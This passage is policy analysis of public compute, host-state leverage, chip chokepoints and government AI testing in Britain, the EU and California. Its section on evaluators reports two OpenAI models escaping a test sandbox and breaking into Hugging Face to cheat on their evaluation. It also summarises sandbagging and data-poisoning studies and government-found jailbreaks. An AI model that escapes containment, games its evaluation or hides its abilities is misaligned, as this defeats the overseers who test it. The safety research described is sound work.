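Public compute programmes vary largely with their purpose. A government that wants to help scientists buys a machine and lets experts rank the applications, as Britain does. One that mainly wants to lower companies' costs can subsidise rented chips, as India and Canada do. One that wants a national model concentrates chips on a few teams and has to judge what they produce. This last approach gives the government the most say over how a team builds its model, because the team needs a lot of compute and has few other ways to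 get it.

The American machines also differ because the chip and cloud companies are domestic, so the Energy Department can share a computer with AMD or Oracle without worrying about foreign control. Its partners get an early showcase for their products and some of the computing time. Canada and Britain, by contrast, are customers of the same companies.

Size explains little of the difference between these programmes, because all the operating machines are small. Isambard-AI, Lux and ABCI together have about 22,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than JUPITER alone. The comparison therefore cannot show what would happen if a government owned a million chips during a severe shortage and offered them to a developer on strict terms, which no government has tried. Hardly any of these programmes sought leverage, so it would also be wrong to count them as failed attempts. The pattern in the last column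 is suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and they differ in wealth, industry and law. But the two places with binding duties both created them by passing a law.

### California's law without its computer

California has tried twice to combine public compute with safety rules. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a plan for a public cloud called CalCompute and made developers of very large models responsible for preventing severe harm. The bill would also have required companies that ran large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

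Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, the law again includes a plan for CalCompute, meant to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's duties on computing clusters. A developer's safety obligations under the law do not depend on whose chips it uses, and the law sets no safety conditions for using CalCompute.

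The safety half took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer.

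Anthropic published a compliance framework before the law took effect. This is only weak evidence of the law's influence, because Anthropic had supported the bill, and it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all voluntarily published safety frameworks years earlier. On frameworks, the law mainly adds legal risk for a company that quietly drops or ignores its own. Requiring companies to report incidents to the state is a more substantial change, since they had previously decided for themselves whether to tell any authority.

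Another weakness of the law, its compute threshold, has become more serious since it passed. The law counts a model as a frontier model only if training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models that year took less than this, so the law's release reports may not cover them. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. From 2027 the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on changing the law's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

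CalCompute, California's planned public cloud platform, has made almost no progress. The state would fully own and host the platform, with staff to run it and help its users, and the California Legislature wanted it within the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 members must first work out the costs, governance and rules of use. By May 2026 the legislature had provided no money for the project. The consortium cannot form until it does, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group campaigning for CalCompute.

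The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. In August 2026 California's official register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed the deadline but no report. Even if the report arrives on time, it would only be a plan for a computer. The state would still need to pay for the machine, choose a supplier and find the electricity.

### Chips, headquarters and customers

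California is an unusually good test because one law provided for both a public computer, CalCompute, and safety duties, and only the duties went into force. If the state's influence had depended on its chips, OpenAI and Anthropic could have ignored the law throughout 2026. Finishing CalCompute would hardly have changed the companies' position. A machine the size of Isambard-AI would add about 0.3% to the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and researchers would probably get priority access.

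CalCompute gave universities and start-ups something to gain from SB 53, which may have helped indirectly by making a safety bill easier to pass. This is speculation, but if it is right, the promise of compute was evidently enough, since the money never came. Compute can be useful in politics even without giving the government anything to withhold from a developer.

That leaves two other possible sources of California's influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, which puts their managers, documents and most important employees within easy reach of its courts. The whistleblower rules would be much weaker if the employees worked elsewhere. California is also a market of nearly 40 million people, with an economy larger than most countries', so a company would still want to sell in the state even if it moved its head office to Texas.

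New York is home to none of the leading AI developers, yet its governor signed the RAISE Act, a law similar to California's, in December 2025. A state can evidently write rules for developers based elsewhere. New York may be less able than California to enforce its rules, though, because investigators in Albany would have to get their evidence from companies on the other side of the country.

Britain has a working public supercomputer, some of the world's best government AI scientists, and Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, but it has no law like California's SB 53. A government that has a developer in its jurisdiction has an opportunity to regulate it, but may not do so.

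California's government also has reasons to hold back, because it collects a great deal of tax from AI companies and their employees, and some of those companies lobbied hard against SB 1047. The bill that became law requires much less. It does not require outside evaluation or a delayed release, and its penalties are small. In the leverage test, a fine can replace V, and s is then zero because a company cannot recover the money elsewhere. With a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected loss from refusing is $500,000. That may be enough to make a company publish a document it has already written, but it would not make the company postpone a model for three months. To require anything that expensive, California would need heavier penalties or the power to keep a model off its market.

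## Hosting private data centres and depending on foreign chips

California can regulate OpenAI partly because OpenAI's managers work there. Few other governments have a frontier developer's head office in their jurisdiction, but many could attract one of its data centres, and private investors would pay for most of it. Such a site can hold far more chips than a public supercomputer. But the host government has no computing time to allocate, so its leverage must come from its ordinary powers over land, electricity and people.

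### What a host state can do

A company that wants to build a data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and usually environmental permits for its cooling water and backup generators. Officials can refuse these or attach conditions, though the law normally restricts what the conditions may cover. In England a planning condition must be relevant to planning and to the development. A council can therefore limit generator noise, but it could hardly demand tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Parliament would have to pass a law to require such tests.

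Electricity gives the host government its strongest physical control over a data centre. A large AI site cannot run for long on backup generators, and a government with the necessary legal power could order the grid operator to disconnect it. That would cut off every customer at the site, including any hospitals or banks that use it.

Inspectors with a legal right of entry can count the chips, read the meters and check the locks, but they cannot tell from looking at a server whether it is training a dangerous model or drafting emails. Courts can order the operator to hand over records that would show this, and penalise local staff who refuse. The host also collects taxes, but these affect safety only if the tax rate depends on a company's safety practices, for instance through a tax break for companies that accept outside evaluation.

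### Models that can leave by cable

Controlling the building gives a host government little control over the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it abroad in about 13 minutes, and the developer probably has copies elsewhere already. A government that seizes the site can stop the chips there, but the model will keep running in other countries.

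The developer can also send users' requests to another data centre. According to Cruzes, work that can wait a few hours is even easier to move. Training is the hardest to move, but developers regularly save the partly trained weights, so an interruption delays the training but seldom destroys the model. The engineers who run the system may work in San Francisco. The local technicians replace broken parts and lack the passwords to see what the chips are doing, so serving them with a court order would achieve little.

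Another state may also claim legal authority over a data centre on the host's territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for such authority. The territorial principle gives a claim to the state where the building stands, and the nationality principle gives one to the home state of the company that operates it. Neither claim amounts to control, which depends on whether the state can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

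The two claims often belong to different states. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment and 56% of investment in projects with a reported AI use. Projects run by domestic operators made up 11% of total investment and 19% of AI investment.

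The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share may be higher. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was 75%. The researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity.

### Location, ownership and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three questions that politicians often treat as one: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can host a lot of compute and still depend on foreign companies for both the data centres and the chips.

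To answer them, the researchers took a census of nine cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They counted each company's cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the method relies on the companies' own websites and customer menus, which list the types of chip available in each region.

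ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, and that these were in 33 countries. Twenty-four countries had chips suitable for training, while the other nine had only chips for running finished models. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

The EU had 27 of the AI regions, the United States 26 and China 22. These counts don't measure capacity, because the census records which types of chip a region has but not how many. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out government supercomputers such as JUPITER and the private clusters on which some frontier developers train. Its figures are therefore a better guide to where customers can rent AI chips than to where frontier training happens.

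Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by their own companies. Chip supply was even more concentrated, with most chips coming from Nvidia. Counting the smaller local providers that the census missed would improve some countries' position on ownership, but probably not on chips. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung found that about 78% of the alternative AI cloud providers it studied had partnerships with Nvidia that gave them preferential access to its chips.

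Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on what a government wants. Local data centres make its supply of compute more secure but use energy, water and land. The second and third levels matter more for safety leverage, because companies and chip suppliers answer to their home governments.

### Abu Dhabi's campus and its American terms

The United Arab Emirates has made one of the largest commitments to hosting data centres. In May 2025, its president and Donald Trump unveiled the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the Emirati company G42 leading a consortium that includes American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt is a cluster called Stargate UAE, part of OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42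 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the cluster's first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026.

The campus needs American chips, and the United States decides who may receive them. A rule of July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), names the organisations that can import advanced AI chips into the country without a licence:

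- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but not Anthropic;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027.

If the two Emirati companies have not become American companies by that date, they must apply again to keep their approval. Any other company can also apply, and the US Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. The UAE's own national champion therefore needs US permission to equip a site in Abu Dhabi.

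American officials set these terms to keep chips away from unapproved users and to advance American interests. In return for easier access, the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The rule does not require developers to test their models, admit outside evaluators or report incidents, and it gives the Emirates no right to ask for any of this. Emirati government agencies can now buy advanced chips for themselves, however, which is a valuable gain for the country.

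The host also bears much of the risk. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The war with Iran has added a military danger. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials are rethinking how and where to build. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a new plan for smaller, hardened sites spread around the country. These would be harder to destroy but less suitable for one very large training run.

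Gulf governments also depend on a single supplier, Nvidia. Hancock (2026) reported in November that turmoil at the company threatened both the Emirati and the Saudi plans (*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

Abu Dhabi may get more influence from investing in AI companies than from hosting their data centres. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has signed several agreements there and that regional funds are discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion. An investor can ask for safety commitments before it pays, and a company that needs that much money might consider them. But the agreements cover energy, investment and public services, and OpenAI could turn to other investors if one demanded too much.

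### Stargate projects in Britain and Norway

In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that they planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, the project rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government. A memorandum of this kind normally obliges neither side to build anything.

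OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, saying it would proceed when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). Its complaint about regulation was mainly about copyright. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing, so British policy may have been only part of the reason for the pause.

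Britain obtained no binding safety duty through the project. If anything, the project put pressure on the government, which had advertised the investment and now had a reason to change its copyright rules to get it back. A safety condition would have given OpenAI one more reason to stay away.

Another British project lost its main customer in October, when Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, near London, over concerns about the power supply. Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease capacity there (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). It was the only customer Nscale had announced for the site (Collins, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, 2026).

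Norway's Stargate data centre project went ahead without OpenAI. OpenAI had discussed taking capacity at Nscale's campus in Narvik and marketed it as Stargate Norway, but never reached an agreement. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there, in addition to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Those 30,000 chips equal about 218,000 H100s by EuroHPC's conversion, which is nine times the capacity of JUPITER.

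Nscale and its customers settled the deal between themselves, and the commercial lease they announced included no safety terms for Norway. The change of tenant suggests that Norway could be stricter with any one customer, since another may be waiting. But OpenAI evidently managed without Narvik, so the threat of exclusion from the site could not have put much pressure on it.

### The bargain before and after construction

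A host's bargaining position should improve once a company has sunk money into a site. Scholars of mining and oil call this the obsolescing bargain, because the terms a company won before digging a mine tend to become obsolete afterwards. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) similarly compares control of AI to states' fight for control of their oil.

The leverage test shows how far the parallel holds. Suppose a developer would spend €3 billion on a building and power equipment and expects the site to be worth €1 billion to it after all its costs. The developer can't recover the €3 billion once it has spent it, so closure would then cost it €4 billion before it found any replacement. The other figures in the table are also hypothetical.

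| Situation | Value at stake (V) | Share replaceable elsewhere (s) | Chance the government acts (q) | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | €1 billion | 90% | 80% | €80 million |
| After, developer owns the site | €4 billion | 40% | 5% | €120 million |
| After, developer rents the site | €1 billion | 90% | 5% | €5 million |

The chance that the government acts falls so sharply after construction because closing a working site would eliminate existing jobs and might require the government to pay compensation under an investment treaty. In this example, the owner has only slightly more to fear after construction than before. It would accept a €4 million outside evaluation both before and after construction, but would refuse a release delay costing €300 million unless it thought the chance of closure was above 12.5%.

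The last row is probably the most realistic for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they mostly rent, which leaves the immovable investment in the hands of a company like Nscale or G42. A long lease with heavy penalties would make it harder for the developer to leave, but the host would still have more leverage over the landlord. It could require the landlord to keep records or check its customers, as gigafactory operators must. Forcing a tenant to delay a model would be much harder.

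AI sites also differ from oil fields because much of the investment goes on chips, which a company can ship abroad and will want to replace within several years. But the host gets a new chance to bargain whenever the company wants to expand, because refusing a second grid connection is easier than closing the first building, and the company would like its new chips next to its old ones. The best time to ask for safety terms is therefore before each phase of expansion, in an agreement that lets the government update the safety tests as models change.

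### American chips for European sites

Every host also depends on suppliers. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) said it had signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware. It described the letters as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. In a joint statement on that deal in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones.

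Having three suppliers may help European buyers get a better price, but it does not protect them from an export ban, because all three companies are American and the US government could stop them all from selling to Europe. The United States could attach conditions to Europe's chip supply far more easily than Europe could impose them on an American developer that uses those chips.

The legal basis for this already exists. According to the Federal Register, American regulations require a licence to export certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department currently enforces it only for some destinations and for companies based in certain countries, such as China. European buyers can usually import chips without a licence because of official guidance, which the department could change without a new law. A ban on sales to Europe would hurt Nvidia and American diplomacy,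 so it may be unlikely. But the United States cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, so European officials have to consider the possibility.

This dependence limits what a European government can threaten. If it shut an American developer out of a gigafactory over a safety dispute, the US government could respond by delaying the chips for the next phase. Chips already installed would keep working, but the site would fall behind. Buying "sovereign" AI products does not remove this risk. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give countries more control over computing and data, but often rearrange their dependencies rather than remove them.

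### ASML, Europe's own chokepoint

Further up the supply chain, Europe has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Factories use lithography to make chips by projecting patterned light onto silicon discs, and the finest circuits require EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, depends on them. In the leverage test, s is close to zero.

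The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine. It applies the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and its own national rules. The European Commission cannot grant or refuse a licence. The United States also has influence, because ASML makes essential parts of its light source in San Diego and American export rules can apply to foreign machines that contain American technology.

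The Netherlands has used this power to keep EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for some of ASML's older types of machine as well. But it did so under American pressure and with American support. In a dispute over the safety practices of OpenAI or Google, the United States would probably be on the other side.

A restriction would also be slow to affect a developer. TSMC would keep using the machines it already has, and new ones take months to install and test. A chip then spends roughly three months in the factory. Chips already in data centres would be unaffected. The Dutch government could have a faster effect by stopping maintenance and spare parts, but this would soon reduce the supply of chips for phones, medical equipment and Europe's own gigafactories.

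Europe also has no simple way to aim the threat at particular AI developers. ASML sells to TSMC, which manufactures for Nvidia, which sells to cloud companies, which rent to developers. The United States can regulate such chains through its foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The EU has no equivalent rule that would cover a chip made with a Dutch machine and installed in a data centre in Texas. Farrell and Newman's point about institutions applies here, since Europe has authority over the hub, ASML, but lacks the laws to use that authority selectively.

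If losing its supply of new chips would cost a developer €20 billion, and it could make up 5% of that, a 2% chance of a cut-off would mean an expected loss of €380 million, more than the €300 million cost of the release delay. But 2% is probably too high for a safety dispute with one company. ASML had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, most of them to a few large chipmakers, and the Dutch government would be risking that business, as well as American retaliation, over a single model. Using the threat even once would also give other countries a reason to finance a competitor, as Hirschman would have expected.

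ASML is more plausible as a deterrent. If the United States cut off Europe's chips in retaliation for a fine under the AI Act, the Netherlands could threaten to stop servicing ASML's machines in American factories. The two threats would be similar, and European officials might enforce the Act with less fear of losing the chips.

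## Public compute for testing models and for safety research

To enforce the AI Act against a frontier developer, European officials need to know what its models can do, and public chips might help them find out. This would increase q in the leverage test, which is the chance that the government acts on a threat.

The developer in the first example would lose €2.7 billion a year if the EU excluded it, even after replacing what it could elsewhere. If officials notice one broken promise in ten and act on half of those, its expected loss from refusing a demand is €135 million. It would take that risk rather than accept a release delay costing €300 million. If better testing lets officials notice six in ten, and they still act on half, the expected loss rises to €810 million and the developer accepts the delay.

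Testing can therefore be very valuable to a government that already has something to withhold. But it requires more than chips, which are often the cheapest part.

### What a government evaluator needs

An evaluator first needs access to the model. The most basic kind is an account like any customer's. A version without safety training is more useful because it shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Evaluators may also want to read the model's reasoning, retrain it or examine its weights. Each step lets them learn more, but also exposes more of the developer's secrets.

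Access does not reveal all the choices behind a developer's safety claims. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

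The staff need unusual skills. A biologist has to judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, and a security expert has to build realistic networks for a model to attack. Engineers also have to get the model to perform at its best, because a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Secure facilities protect unreleased models and classified knowledge about weapons, and they also have to keep the models they test from escaping. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. A government laboratory that tests models' hacking skills runs the same risk.

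### Whose chips do the work

When an evaluator tests a closed model, the model normally runs on the developer's servers. The evaluator needs ordinary computers to send the tasks and record the results, and perhaps a budget for usage fees, which can be modest. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project led from Princeton University, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Tests in which an agent works for days cost more per run, but even the attacks on Firefox described earlier cost about $1,000 for each version.

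An evaluator needs its own or rented chips for experiments that change a model or look inside it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI researchers and their collaborators studied whether a model could hide its abilities during a test. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Tests based only on answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Retraining the models on a single correct example, which an evaluator with an ordinary customer account could not have done, restored the hidden abilities every time. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart.

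The data-poisoning study that AISI ran with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute needed far more compute, because the researchers trained 72 models from scratch. They hid malicious documents in the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Many people had assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

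The table gives the estimated compute for several jobs, assuming the same chip speed and 40% utilisation as in the JUPITER calculation, and 48 chips for each copy of a large model.

| Job | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat | about 100 | $200 | almost none |
| Repeat the poisoning study | 180,000 | $360,000 | 0.4% |
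| Run ten copies of a large open model for 30 days | 346,000 | $690,000 | 0.7% |
| Train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $14 million | 15% |

The true figures could easily be twice as high, because small training runs often use chips inefficiently and researchers repeat failed experiments. Still, a national machine far too small to interest OpenAI could support dozens of studies like the second one each year.

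### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 with £100 million. It says it now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and over £15 million to award in grants. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute, a figure that includes planned machines as well as working ones. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

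AISI also buys outside expertise. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* records a July 2025 contract for a partner to help test whether models can hack or act on their own. Eighteen suppliers bid for the contract.

Developers let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release, but no British law requires them to. Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AISI has since expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research agreement. But AISI can test open models without anyone's permission. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

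The best-documented case of AISI changing a developer's safeguards concerns OpenAI. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards and a version of the model that would comply with dangerous requests. It also switched off some protections so testers could examine others separately. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports on weaknesses. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had responded with engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and more training for the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

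Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025. British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Anthropic redesigned the underlying safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

This evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which like to be seen cooperating with governments, and neither published measurements that would let an outsider judge how much safer its products became. But they had little reason to invent weaknesses in their products. AISI did influence the companies, but this was not leverage, because they wanted to find the faults. The tests also ran mainly on the companies' systems, and Britain mainly contributed staff and knowledge.

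AISI relies on developers' cooperation, and a developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. Other parts of the British programme could also come to depend on developers. HM Treasury is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab relies on those credits, the companies will gain leverage over the government because they can withhold them.

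### The AI Office's smaller team

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require access to a model for testing. It has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary reply that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members*. Stan put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in late July. On either count, AISI has well over twice as many technical staff, although it has no law to enforce.

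In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave several reasons for the gap. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed but far below what frontier developers pay. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Staff had to be EU citizens, and officials felt pressure to balance nationalities. AISI could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI that year.

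The office has filled some of the gaps. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Applications for the job closed in December 2024. But Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting from late September that the office was still building the technical expertise it needs. Eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

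Contractors do part of the work. The European Commission's call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides their share into six lots, five of which cover particular risks such as hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the total value at €9 million.

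FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads the consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work. The consortium will set out how someone might misuse a model and develop tests for each scenario. It will then try to break models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new developments. This gives the AI Office access to specialists whom the citizenship rule prevents it from employing directly.

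If all six contracts last three years, the tender provides €3 million a year. AISI spends that much in about two weeks. The contractors can test closed models through the developers' servers, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to delay them. The EU already has a supercomputer, JUPITER, that could run experiments on open models. The AI Office would need computing time on it and people to use it, but not a new supercomputer.

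### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems first. Most were American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Britain also had early access, and AISI published its own tests of the model's hacking abilities that month. The European Commission had no access.

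For weeks, the Commission had asked Anthropic for access to its cyber model. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that the talks had not led to access. Anthropic did not attend the hearing, citing short notice. A few days later OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office, governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times.

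The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that it would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers took effect in August. In late May officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask in person, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June.

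The American export order of June then blocked ENISA's promised access, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, concluded that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept it. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

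Washington soon lifted the restrictions, but relations with Brussels stayed tense. The European Parliament asked Anthropic's head of public policy to testify on 14 July, but the company sent a member of its technical staff instead. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that one Dutch MEP concluded Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". At the same hearing, Sioli presented a new EU plan on cybersecurity and AI as a blueprint for organising access to such models and choosing trusted users.

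ENISA received access to Mythos 5 in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier confirming on 10 September that the agency was testing it. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), the agency received access three months after Anthropic promised it, and still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

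### Why Britain and not Brussels?

Expertise is the most common explanation. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic wanted to use only the best outside testers and to minimize leaks and bureaucracy. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and noted AISI's track record. Expertise probably mattered, since AISI had already found faults in Anthropic's safeguards. But OpenAI was willing to work with the AI Office as it was, and many of the companies in Glasswing had no record of testing AI models.

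Secure facilities may have mattered for similar reasons. AISI works closely with Britain's intelligence agencies, which are used to guarding secrets. But Constantin reports that Anthropic gave roughly 200 organisations access to the preview, so it evidently did not require all of them to have a government-grade laboratory.

The American government clearly affected the later stages. It had opposed wider access in the spring, and its export order blocked ENISA in June. Britain's close intelligence partnership with the United States may have made British access easier to accept. OpenAI is subject to the same government and still shared its model with Europe, but Washington had clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI and was particularly worried about Mythos.

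The effect of legal powers is harder to assess. In May the AI Office could only ask for access. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect, which suggests that they helped. But Anthropic had offered it at the end of May, perhaps because it expected the Commission to have those powers soon or because it wanted European help with fixing software. The access also went to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, and Mythos 5.1 stayed closed even with the powers in force.

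Compute is the least convincing explanation. Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic arranged, so testers didn't need a supercomputer to use it, and the EU's public machines were larger than Britain's. Compute might have helped indirectly, years before the dispute, by attracting researchers to AISI and supporting the work that earned its reputation. Even then, it would have mattered only in combination with good staff.

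One case is not enough to separate these explanations, because Britain differed from the EU in expertise, security arrangements and relations with Washington. In Europe, the export restrictions ended and the legal powers began about a month apart, both before ENISA got access. OpenAI's offer is the most useful comparison, because the same Commission got a different answer from another company. It suggests that no European shortcoming made access impossible. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival, and its model may have worried Washington less.

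A better test would compare Britain with a government that differs from it in only one respect, such as a close American ally with no comparable institute. If the AI Office formally demands access to the next dangerous model and gets it within days, legal power will also look more important than it does now.

### Compute for outside researchers

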